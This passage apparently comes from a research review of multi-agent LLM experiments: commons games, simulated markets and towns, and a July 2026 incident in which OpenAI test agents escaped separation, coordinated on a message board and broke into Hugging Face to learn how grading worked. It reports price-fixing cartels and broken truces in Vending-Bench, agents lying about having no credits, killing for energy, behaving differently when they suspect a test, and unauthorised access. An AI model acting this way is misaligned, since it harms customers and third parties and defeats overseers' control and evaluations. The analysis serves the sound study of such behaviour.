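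Two other scenarios have the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a common pasture, and in the other, factory owners decide how much to produce when every unit pollutes a shared river. The researchers worded the instructions to explain the rules without encouraging either greed or cooperation.

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, all now long out of date. GPT-4o did best, preserving the resource in 8 of 15 runs (53%), followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47%, GPT-4-turbo at 40%, the open model Qwen-110B at 20% and GPT-4 at 7%. The other ten models never preserved the resource for the full year. Most of them usually emptied it in the first month, which gave each agent 20 units out of a possible 120.

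Poor arithmetic and foresight seem to have caused much of the failure. When the researchers asked the models to choose a catch without consulting a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also preserved the resource for longer. That correlation is weak evidence by itself, since stronger models tend to do better at everything.

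A better test added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Survival time rose by four months on average, and each agent's total take rose by 29 units. Piatti and colleagues call this universalisation, after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which they would otherwise have had to work out, and that number may have helped more than the moral idea.

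Discussion also limited overuse, which rose by 22% when Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four best models. When the agents could talk, they agreed in most conversations on a limit at or below the sustainable one. They used over half of their messages to negotiate and only about 1% to make excuses or punish someone for breaking a norm. Cooperation here thus relied much less on open threats than a trigger strategy does, although an agent could still have expected the others to take more if it took more.

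Piatti and colleagues also ran something close to a replacement test. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months, and then a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and not to care about the others. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and shares became much less equal. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first and cut back after the others talked to it, so an agreement can sometimes outlast a change of members. The fall in survival is a difference of only three runs out of fifteen, which could be chance. The newcomer also had a different goal from the founders, so the experiment tests how a group copes with a selfish member more than whether its habits survive ordinary turnover.

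### Newer models and longer reasoning

Newer models appear to do better at the lake. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a modified GovSim fishery. With plenty of fish and no extra institutions, 72.5% of 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds. That is an average across all eight models, some of them small, whereas the best single model in 2024 achieved 53%. The comparison is loose because Rehm's agents each needed 7 tonnes a round to stay in the game, which may have given them a sensible amount to aim for. The 2024 scores also include the pasture and the river, where the models did worse than at the lake.

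Newer models can still exhaust a resource when it is scarce. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, simulated four households that have spare electricity by day and run short at night. Each needs 10 kWh at night and has 7.25 kWh to spare from the day, so together they need another 11 kWh a round. They can draw it from a shared reserve that holds up to $K=60$ kWh and starts half full. A reserve of $S$ grows each day by

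$$rS\left(1-\frac{S}{K}\right)$$

which is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full. A household can also switch off some of its appliances, contribute spare electricity to the reserve or pay for backup power from the grid.

Each run used four copies of one model for 24 rounds. The agents could not communicate, did not know how long the run would last, and saw only the current state of the reserve. The researchers told each agent to maintain its own supply and warned it that heavy use could reduce future capacity for the whole group. They varied only the growth rate $r$. The table shows the average fraction by which the reserve fell short of half its capacity, so 0 means it never ended a round below that level.

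| Largest possible growth per round | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 11.00 kWh | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10.00 kWh | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 9.17 kWh | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The agents maintained the reserve as long as it could grow as fast as they needed to draw on it, but at the lowest growth rate they drained it in 29 of 30 runs.

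The agents could have avoided this. The shortfall was 1.83 kWh a round, which is less than half a kilowatt-hour per household, or about 5% of each household's use at night. If the agents had cut nothing and contributed nothing, the reserve would have run out in about the tenth round. It ran out between rounds 14 and 20 on average, depending on the model. The agents therefore seem to have slowed the decline without stopping it, and as a result more than 90% of their backup power came in the second half of the run.

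Selfishness alone does not explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely self-interested households would preserve the reserve at every growth rate if they valued service in the next round at 95% of service now. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as Grok did. Valuing the next round at 90% is mathematically the same as expecting a 10% chance that the run will end after each round, or an average of ten rounds. The agents did not know that there would be 24, so some of their apparent impatience may have been a reasonable guess about how long the run would last. The researchers add that poor planning, a partial understanding of how the reserve renews itself or a failure to coordinate could have produced the same pattern.

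More reasoning did not reliably help. At the lowest growth rate, high reasoning effort cut Gemini's shortfall from 0.46 to 0.10 but made no clear difference to GPT's or Grok's. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) even found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games like Banchio and Mantegazza's, in which players pay into a shared pool.

These findings may be compatible, because the two kinds of game reward different choices. In a single round of a public goods game, a selfish player always does best to contribute nothing, whereas patient selfish users of the lake do best to limit their use if the others will too. Better reasoning could therefore make a model less cooperative in the public goods game and more cooperative at the lake, with no change in its goals.

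### Larger groups

Most of these experiments use four or five agents, because every decision requires a call to a model. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by having each model write a strategy once, first in words and then as a program. The programs could respond to earlier rounds, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 without further model calls. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini for "collective" strategies that served the group and "selfish" ones that served the individual.

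In one version of the commons, each of $n$ players takes either $1/(2n)$ or $1/n$ of the stock. If everyone takes the smaller share, half the stock remains and it grows back completely. If everyone takes the larger share, nothing remains. The players are anonymous and see only how many of them took the smaller share in the previous round.

A group can do poorly even when researchers instruct every member to serve it. When 64 collective Gemini strategies played together, they achieved only about half of the possible welfare, which Willis and colleagues measure on a scale from the worst possible total reward to the best. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well at every group size.

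Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude, and who tended to copy users whose agents had earned more. After 2,000 generations of copying, the outcome depended heavily on the size of the groups in which the agents met:

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% |
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
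| Preventing a disaster | 57% | 23% |

In the third game, at least half of the players must contribute or everyone loses a benefit.

Small groups help because some consist entirely of cooperators by chance. If half of all users choose collective strategies, about one in 16 four-member groups will contain only cooperators. These groups earn a lot, so other users copy them. A group of 64 would almost never consist entirely of cooperators. In mixed groups, selfish members earn more than collective ones. Selection can favour groups whose members cooperate, as in the argument about rogue swarms, but in this model it did so only when the groups were small. The model leaves out communication and reputation, which might let larger groups cooperate.

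Agents can overuse a system's capacity as well as a stock that runs down. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system that could handle a limited number of requests. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or one for every 20,500 requests.

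Anthropic presents this as a failure of conformity, in which agents built on the same model all make the same bad choice. Conformity probably made matters worse, but each agent also had its own reason to ask more often once the others did. Agents built on different models might well have flooded the queue too. Neither this overload nor a real one that Willis and colleagues mention required anyone to intend it. In the real case, programs that collect training data for language models competed to download from small code-hosting sites and took some of them offline.

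### Leaders and laws

People often protect a commons by setting up institutions, and two experiments let language models do the same. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) used a version of GovSim in which candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected a leader before each harvest. The leader published a policy, reported on the harvest, truthfully or not, and opened the discussion, but could not force anyone to obey. Each candidate had one of four personalities, ranging from competitive (maximising its own reward at the group's expense) to altruistic. Prosocial candidates cared about the group without neglecting themselves.

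Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55% more in total than leaderless groups and survived more than twice as long. The table shows the results for eight GPT-4o agents that the researchers had encouraged to be honest. Runs lasted at most six rounds.

| Leadership | Total harvest | Rounds survived | Runs that reached the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
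| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Permanent, altruistic | 182 | 5.2 | 80% |
| Permanent, individualistic | 165 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Permanent, competitive | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Elections did better than permanent leaders on average, mainly because voters seldom chose competitive candidates, but they did worse than appointing a prosocial leader. Half of the agents in the elected groups were candidates, including at least one who cared about the group's reward, whereas the leaderless groups contained only neutral agents. Some of the improvement over leaderless groups may therefore come from this different mix of agents rather than from electing a leader.

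We learn more about group aims from the permanent leaders. Changing the personality of one of the eight agents raised the survival rate from 0% to 90%. The researchers had written the prosocial groups' purpose into one member's instructions, although it might have looked like the groups' own.

Rehm gave agents more power by letting them propose laws after each harvest. The laws were short computer programs that took effect if a majority approved them. A law could limit catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member. An agent starved and left the game permanently if its catch and savings together could not supply the 7 tonnes it needed each round.

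When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with self-government lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of runs without it. After correction for the number of comparisons, that difference could be due to chance. Self-government hardly helped when Rehm gradually reduced the lake's capacity to 56 tonnes, which can sustain a catch of 28 tonnes, exactly enough for four of the five agents. Only 2.5% of runs with self-government then avoided starvation, and none of the runs without laws did.

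The agents usually recognized what would help, since they often proposed expelling somebody. Laws whose preview named the agent to be expelled made up 17% of all proposals, but only 1.6% of these laws passed. Voters were much more willing to support an expulsion when they did not see a name. Rehm took one law and varied only the timing of its expulsion. The law won 8% of votes when it would expel a named agent at once, and 55% when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap.

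Under severe scarcity, longer reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 tonnes each raised the rate of survival without starvation to 27.5%. With longer reasoning, all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. With the treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members and mostly shared out the reserve. The agents could therefore reach the same survival rate by expelling members or by supporting them, and their choice depended on what they had available.

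This experiment also provides evidence about sacrifice, the strongest of the four marks of a collective drive. Rehm asked individual models to vote on a fixed law that would remove them, and varied one sentence in the prompt. Under severe scarcity, approval ranged from 2.5% to 91%, and it rose sharply when the sentence appealed to a duty to the community. Because approval depended so heavily on one sentence, the models' willingness to sacrifice themselves is better explained by how a single model responds to instructions than by loyalty to a group.

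In the full simulations, agents sometimes proposed a general rule for expulsion and then learned from a preview whom it would remove. With seven of the eight models, agents were less likely to vote for their own proposal if it would remove them than if it would remove someone else. Agents using Qwen 3.5 122B voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the rule would remove another agent and 3% when it would remove them.

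## Simulated businesses, marketplaces and societies

Some simulations give agents far more freedom than a pricing game or a shared lake. An agent may run a shop for a year, haggle with suppliers, lie to rivals, write laws or set fire to a building. Researchers then read the logs to find out what it did, so they can see behavior that nobody had thought to test for. But long runs are expensive, so there are usually few of them, and so much happens in each that it is hard to identify causes.

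### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, built a simulation in which language-model agents run vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which one agent manages a machine for a simulated year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest. According to TechFeed, the agent starts with \$500, a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score depends only on the final bank balance.

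In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, each agent knew that its rivals were AI agents, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine. Customers almost always pick the cheapest product, as Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes, so price wars start easily.

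The instructions tell agents to "do whatever it takes" to maximise their bank balance. When Andon Labs tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the prompt also threatened to shut down agents that earned less than their rivals, according to the reference page *Andon Labs*. If only the most profitable agents survive, a cartel that raises every balance equally helps nobody, and a member does best by agreeing to a high price and then undercutting it.

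### Who formed cartels

The reports of price-fixing begin in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. According to the fan site Claude World, it organised a cartel on its own initiative and recruited all three of its competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Futurism reports that it also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers, harming its partners' businesses while cooperating with them on price.

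Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview also formed cartels. In May, Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.8 still did so, but less often. In one run, it agreed to a rival's proposal, raised its prices for core drinks by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that cut their prices, and warned one of them that it and a third seller had larger reserves and would outlast that agent. This is a reward-punishment strategy, and a much more explicit one than the mild reactions of the GPT-4 sellers in the pricing experiments.

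Opus 4.8 sometimes charged too much even when there was no cartel. It priced Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning". A high price in the Arena is therefore poor evidence of collusion unless the emails or the agent's reasoning show an agreement.

The clearest numbers come from Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026), which compared Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In five Arena runs, Fable 5 proposed every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did, although GPT-5.5 had joined price cartels in an earlier round against Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 may have acted differently because its competitors had changed, or five runs may be too few to show its usual behavior.

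Andon Labs then ran 24 more simulations of other businesses, 12 with each Claude model. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 and Opus 4.8 in 4. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents. That explains only part of the gap, because the share of its emails about coordination was more than double that of Opus 4.8.

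These counts can also miss collusion. Fable 5 once refused a cartel invitation in writing while planning to match its competitors' higher prices. NeuronFeed quotes its reasoning that this "would likely maximize profit for everyone". Anyone who counted only explicit agreements would record this tacit collusion as good behaviour, though customers would pay much the same as under an explicit cartel.

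Fable 5 organised cartels but finished last in the Arena, behind both GPT-5.5, which stayed out of them, and Opus 4.8. Similarly, Lee's Gemini sellers kept prices high and earned less than the sellers that undercut them. But Fable 5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 when it ran a machine alone, so poor business skills may explain its last place.

### Who broke them

In July, Andon Labs put GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in the Arena together. All three paid \$1.50 per bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than \$2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately cut its own price to \$2.14, according to a news account that Reece (2026) quotes.

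Suppose 90 customers a day always choose the cheapest bottle. If all three sellers hold the price at \$2.15, each sells 30 bottles and earns \$19.50. A seller that cuts its price by one cent sells all 90 and earns \$57.60, which is \$38.10 more. But if the others respond by selling at cost, it then loses the \$19.50 a day it would have earned, which cancels the gain within two days. In a business that lasts a year, undercutting is profitable only if the other sellers retaliate weakly or slowly, or if the cartel would have collapsed anyway.

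TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts do not rank the models by trustworthiness, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed price floors and a division of products.

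The model that broke the most truces did not win the Arena. Sol finished with about \$7,400, Opus 5 with about \$7,000 and Kimi K3 with about \$3,200. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 won with \$11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average from five solo runs.

The betrayals are among the better evidence in this report against a collective drive. If the agents had such a drive, they should have kept to the agreement even when breaking it was more profitable. Instead, they proposed high prices, got their partners to promise to charge them, and then undercut those partners. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate that competitor's prices. This is a kind of power-seeking, but it would give one member power over another without making the group stronger.

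### Training that encouraged the misconduct

Anthropic attributes part of this behaviour to Opus 4.7's training in business skills and in coping with hostile agents, which it found had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. The company removed this training for Opus 4.8. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this explanation from the system card, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model.

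Andon Labs found no instance in which Opus 4.8 used the deception or power-seeking of its predecessors, such as lying about refunds. Price-fixing was the only earlier misconduct that remained. Opus 4.8 was also a worse trader than Opus 4.7. It sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, including over \$9,000 in one run for a supposed membership, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high.

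The comparison is not enough to conclude that the business training caused the cartels, because Opus 4.8 was a new model that also differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. Some of its poor trading came from the highest reasoning setting, which probably used up the model's working memory, and it did much better at a lower setting. An agent may also form fewer cartels simply because it is bad at bargaining. A clean test would train the same model with and without the business material and change nothing else.

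Still, a change in how Anthropic trained one model seems to have changed how often groups containing it colluded, which suggests that much of the tendency to collude comes from the individual models. The tendency also returned quickly. Andon Labs published its results for Fable 5, which it described as a partial step back, only 12 days after those for Opus 4.8.

### Agents that trade for people

In some simulated or experimental markets, agents represent buyers and sellers, not just rival firms. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents bought and sold on behalf of 69 people and struck 186 deals. People whose agents ran on a stronger model got better terms. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation, customer agents request goods or services and business agents reply with offers. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer they received, so a business could gain more by answering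 quickly than by offering good value.

Neither project was designed to detect collusion, so the absence of cartels from their findings is weak evidence about whether such agents would form them. Sellers in Project Deal also had little opportunity to collude, because people were selling their own belongings, and someone selling the only bicycle has no rival to fix prices with. Magentic Marketplace would be better for such a test because many businesses can offer the same thing. Researchers could let the business agents message one another in half the runs and compare what customers pay.

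Both projects did find that some agents do better than others in the same market. If stronger models get better terms, money moves from people with weak agents to people with strong ones, even when the strong agents don't coordinate. Someone who saw only the totals might mistake this for the strong agents acquiring resources as a group.

### Ten agents in a town

In *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), ten agents live in and run a simulated town for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. The agents have over 120 tools and keep diaries, records of events and notes on their relationships. Each has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, but may do anything the tools allow.

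The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but agents have tools for punching, stealing and burning buildings. Agents hold credits. They also lose energy over time and die if they run out. Anyone at the town hall can propose a law, which passes with 70% of the votes. Laws can redistribute credits, create new agents or remove existing ones.

The researchers ran one town on each of four models and a fifth town on a mixture of all four. In the table, the crime rate is the share of an agent's actions that were punches, thefts or arson. The last column counts lies that the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

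| Town | Alive at the end | Crime rate | Constitutional articles added | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 12 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 0.04–4.2%, depending on the model | 15 | 12 |

All the agents in the Grok town died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents all died too, but with hardly any violence. They never voted on anything and failed to coordinate.

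Each row describes one representative run of a town. Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times and say that the broad outcome was the same each time, but they make no statistical claims. The ten agents in a town are not independent observations, because one early fire or theft can affect how everybody behaves afterwards. The agents ran on each company's cheaper models, so the table is a poor guide to what those companies' best models would do.

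Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. This town looks most like a group with a common purpose, but its near-unanimity seems to have depended on the shared model, since ten copies of one model are likely to agree about most things anyway. In the mixed town, which had the same rules and where agents voted even more, only around 55% of votes were in favour.

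The same orderly town also had the most confirmed lies. In almost all of them, an agent announced that it had no credits left and would shut down unless others sent it some, while the records showed that it still had credits to spend. These agents were exploiting their neighbours' generosity for private gain. The count excludes 11 other deceptions that were part of declared experiments within the town.

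Akkil and colleagues checked corrupt bargains in the same way and found many more offers than completed deals. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and offered five bribes. Across all five towns, the records confirmed no completed bribes and only two completed vote trades, one of which the recipient later repudiated and refunded. An automated classifier also flagged 28 lies in the mixed town, but the records confirmed 12. Studies that detect collusion by reading agents' messages could overstate it just as badly unless they also check what the agents did.

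The mixed town is the researchers' main evidence that an agent's conduct depends on its neighbours. Grok agents committed crimes in 4.6% of their actions when they lived among copies of themselves and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The drop is large, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and one of them committed nine of their ten crimes. The all-Grok town was also collapsing, which may have given its agents more reason to steal and fight. The evidence that badly behaved neighbours affect Claude is three crimes in 8,168 actions.

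Two episodes in the mixed town come closer to a joint project that nobody assigned. After seven of the ten agents had died, the survivors passed a law to create a new agent called Lux, prepared a welcome procedure and published a letter to it, but the platform never added Lux to the town. This looks like a group trying to preserve itself, but each survivor had its own reasons to want another helper, and the town's designers had given voters the power to create agents.

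In the other episode, a Claude agent called Lovely analysed 2,110 recorded actions, related aggression to scientific output and registered four predictions to check later. Akkil and colleagues describe a research programme shared by the two Claude agents, but only one of the four earlier town papers that Lovely cited was by the other Claude agent, so the collaboration seems limited. Both agents also ran on the same model, and Anthropic's writing workshop had already shown that copies of a model can arrive at the same interests independently.

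### Sharing and killing on a grid

A simpler simulation leaves out the laws and gives agents no goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic model of creatures that gather food on a grid. An agent uses 1 unit of energy to stay still and 2 to move, gains 50 when it finds food, and dies when it has no energy left. It may share energy with nearby agents, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy.

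With plenty of food and no way to share or attack, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. Each agent chose for itself from a short list of actions that included reproducing, so the population's rising energy consumption need not reflect a collective drive to expand. Each agent also received a status report that listed its descendants and how long it had survived. The report and the list of actions may have suggested to the agents what the game was about.

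The researchers then allowed agents to share and attack, and capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared a lot and occasionally killed other agents, even when food was available. GPT-4.1-mini agents kept trying to reproduce and rarely shared.

They also measured whether agents moved together. If $N$ agents each move one step in some direction $\vec{v}_i$, the score is

$$\phi=\frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N}\vec{v}_i\right|$$

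The movement alignment score is 1 if all agents move in the same direction and 0 if their moves cancel out. For example, three agents going east and one going north score about 0.79. GPT-4.1-mini agents around one patch of food sometimes scored above 0.8 early on, and the scores at the two patches varied independently. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this as a sign of distinct social groups, or "cultures". However, copies of one model that see the same food would also walk towards it together, so the score cannot distinguish a culture from correlated behaviour.

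In the scarcity test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. The table shows how often agents attacked or shared. For the last column, the prompt included one extra sentence identifying the agent as a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, with the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
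| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never attacked. Every attack rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each combination, so 83% probably means five out of six. With so few trials, the true rate behind that 83% could be anywhere from about 36% to over 99%. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but this fits their data poorly because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

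In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told single agents to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when it led through deadly poison. They take this as evidence of a survival instinct that can override a task. But the prompt said that an agent would die soon after stepping on the poison, so the agents might have stayed away because they expected to die before reaching the treasure. Instrumental convergence predicts that kind of caution in an agent that cares only about its task.

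If language models do have a survival instinct, it belongs to each agent separately. GPT-4o agents killed each other for energy, even though all the agents in a trial ran on the same model. Anthropic's identical copies also sabotaged each other's work when their tasks conflicted. The Claude agents shared, but sharing could not keep a pair alive without food.

### Agents that suspect a simulation

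One sentence about a game appears to have cut GPT-4o's attacks from five in six to one in six. A drop at least that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the effect is probably real for that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it. An agent's beliefs about whether its world is real can therefore change the behaviour these simulations are supposed to measure.

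In the vending business, models often used the same belief as an excuse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Opus 4.8 noticed that it had a tool for reporting unfair behaviour, wondered whether anyone would report it for collusion, and went ahead. Another time, it declined to collude because it was risky and probably against the rules.

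Some of this may be ordinary game-playing. Mowshowitz compares lying to a supplier in Vending-Bench with lying to an opponent in the board game Diplomacy, where deception is part of the game, and says he would maximise profits in Vending-Bench too. The comparison is partly fair, but the agents were told only to do whatever it took, not that deception was part of the game. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, which is odd if it thought nothing in the simulation mattered. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that others could easily detect. It might equally have learned to refuse conduct labelled as fraud.

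Suspecting a test can also make models behave better. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that Opus 4.8 uses to represent being in a test, its misaligned behaviour increased moderately. Collusion rates in the Arena could therefore be higher or lower than in a real market, and researchers cannot simply correct them in one direction.

Newer models are also better at telling imitations from real use. DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Opus 4.8 could tell real records of its use from imitations 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. The model had more trouble when Anthropic built its tests inside a copy of the coding environment where people use it. A comparable test for collusion would need an equally convincing market, probably one with records from real shops and no instruction to do whatever it takes.

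## A case of unintended coordination among hundreds of agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during cybersecurity tests in which the company had meant to keep them separate. They gained access to outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had assigned them a joint project or put them in a shared world to observe their behavior. Because the case wasn't a planned experiment, it has no comparison group, and more than one explanation fits most of what happened.

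The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report came out in August, on the same day as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

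### Who took part

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the largest project, the intrusion into Hugging Face. When that project began to grow rapidly, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined it, though some may have taken part only briefly.

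These agents had a lot in common before they exchanged any messages. About 95% of those in the intrusion ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were also stuck on their tasks. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

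The agents ran on the same model and faced the same problem, which can explain why so many of them went looking for help. But once they had found one another, the group also influenced what its members did, though not all of them equally. OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent approved the step and set a deadline. Other agents saw what was happening on the board and refused to take part.

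### Reasons for joining

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during the busiest hour and tag their motives. Each agent could get several tags. The table shows six of the seven tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the tests were graded | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Gaining access or resources that many agents could use | 66 |
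| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents or strengthening the group | 21 |

About 60% of the agents joined mainly because of grading, and about 30% mainly because of solutions or earlier attempts. Most therefore joined because they expected it to help them pass their own tests. If they had mainly wanted to serve the group, the last reason should have been much more common.

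The third reason is the most relevant to a drive for resources, because many agents sought access without knowing exactly how they would use it. OpenAI also found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the collective. But instrumental convergence predicts similar behavior from a single agent that doesn't know what will help it pass.

The project did not improve the agents' scores, because it rested on a mistaken belief about how OpenAI graded the tests. The belief spread through the board, and hundreds of agents acted on it for days. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, points out that a group can coordinate well while its beliefs are wrong. In this case, the shared mistake also gave each agent its own reason to keep working, so the long effort is not evidence that the group wanted something its members did not.

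### Coordinators and conventions

A few agents assigned work to others. The most active one sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of those on the board while it was running. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent. Agents specialised, passed parts of their assignments on to others, and developed rules for claiming a job, pausing shared work and vetoing a plan.

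*The Hermon Moment* (2026) warns against describing this as an organisation with a leader. The most active coordinator did not run the intrusion into Hugging Face, which other agents coordinated. It sent some assignments for that project, hoping to advance its own plans, and seems to have lost interest when the results did not help. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but they had learned words like these from human writing, so the words are weak evidence about what kind of group it was.

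The conventions had more than one origin. On July 9, one agent set up a personal mailbox and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. Its mailbox received messages. Within a day other agents were using mailboxes too, and at least one had clearly copied the idea. Copying requires contact between agents, unlike correlated behaviour, in which copies of a model invent the same thing separately.

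The rules worked unevenly. In one case, an agent waited for an absent colleague, announced a countdown, and took over the job only when nobody objected. The colleague later thanked it. In another, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Some agents ignored requests to pause and blocked other agents' work.

*Liquid intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the agents barely distinguished themselves from one another, so that the collective was one fragmentary agent. The conflicts count against this, as does the agents' concern about impersonation, which led at least 19 of them to adopt a way of proving who had written a message.

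Agents can divide up work without sharing a goal. If 100 agents all need the same information, each gains by searching a different place and sharing what it finds. But a purely selfish agent would do even better by reading the board and leaving the searching to others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding of this kind. Agents often posted discoveries that did not help with their own tests, and explicit trades were rare. Self-interest alone therefore does not explain the cooperation very well.

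### Agents that put their own tests at risk

Some agents went further and risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to get information for the others. Several crashed or ended their own runs. Unlike a seller who loses money in a price war, an agent that does this cannot gain from it later. Of the evidence so far, this comes closest to showing members making sacrifices for a group's benefit.

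The agents that volunteered usually gave up little, however. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left. Many volunteers also believed they had already spoiled their chance of passing, and recruiters used this to persuade them.

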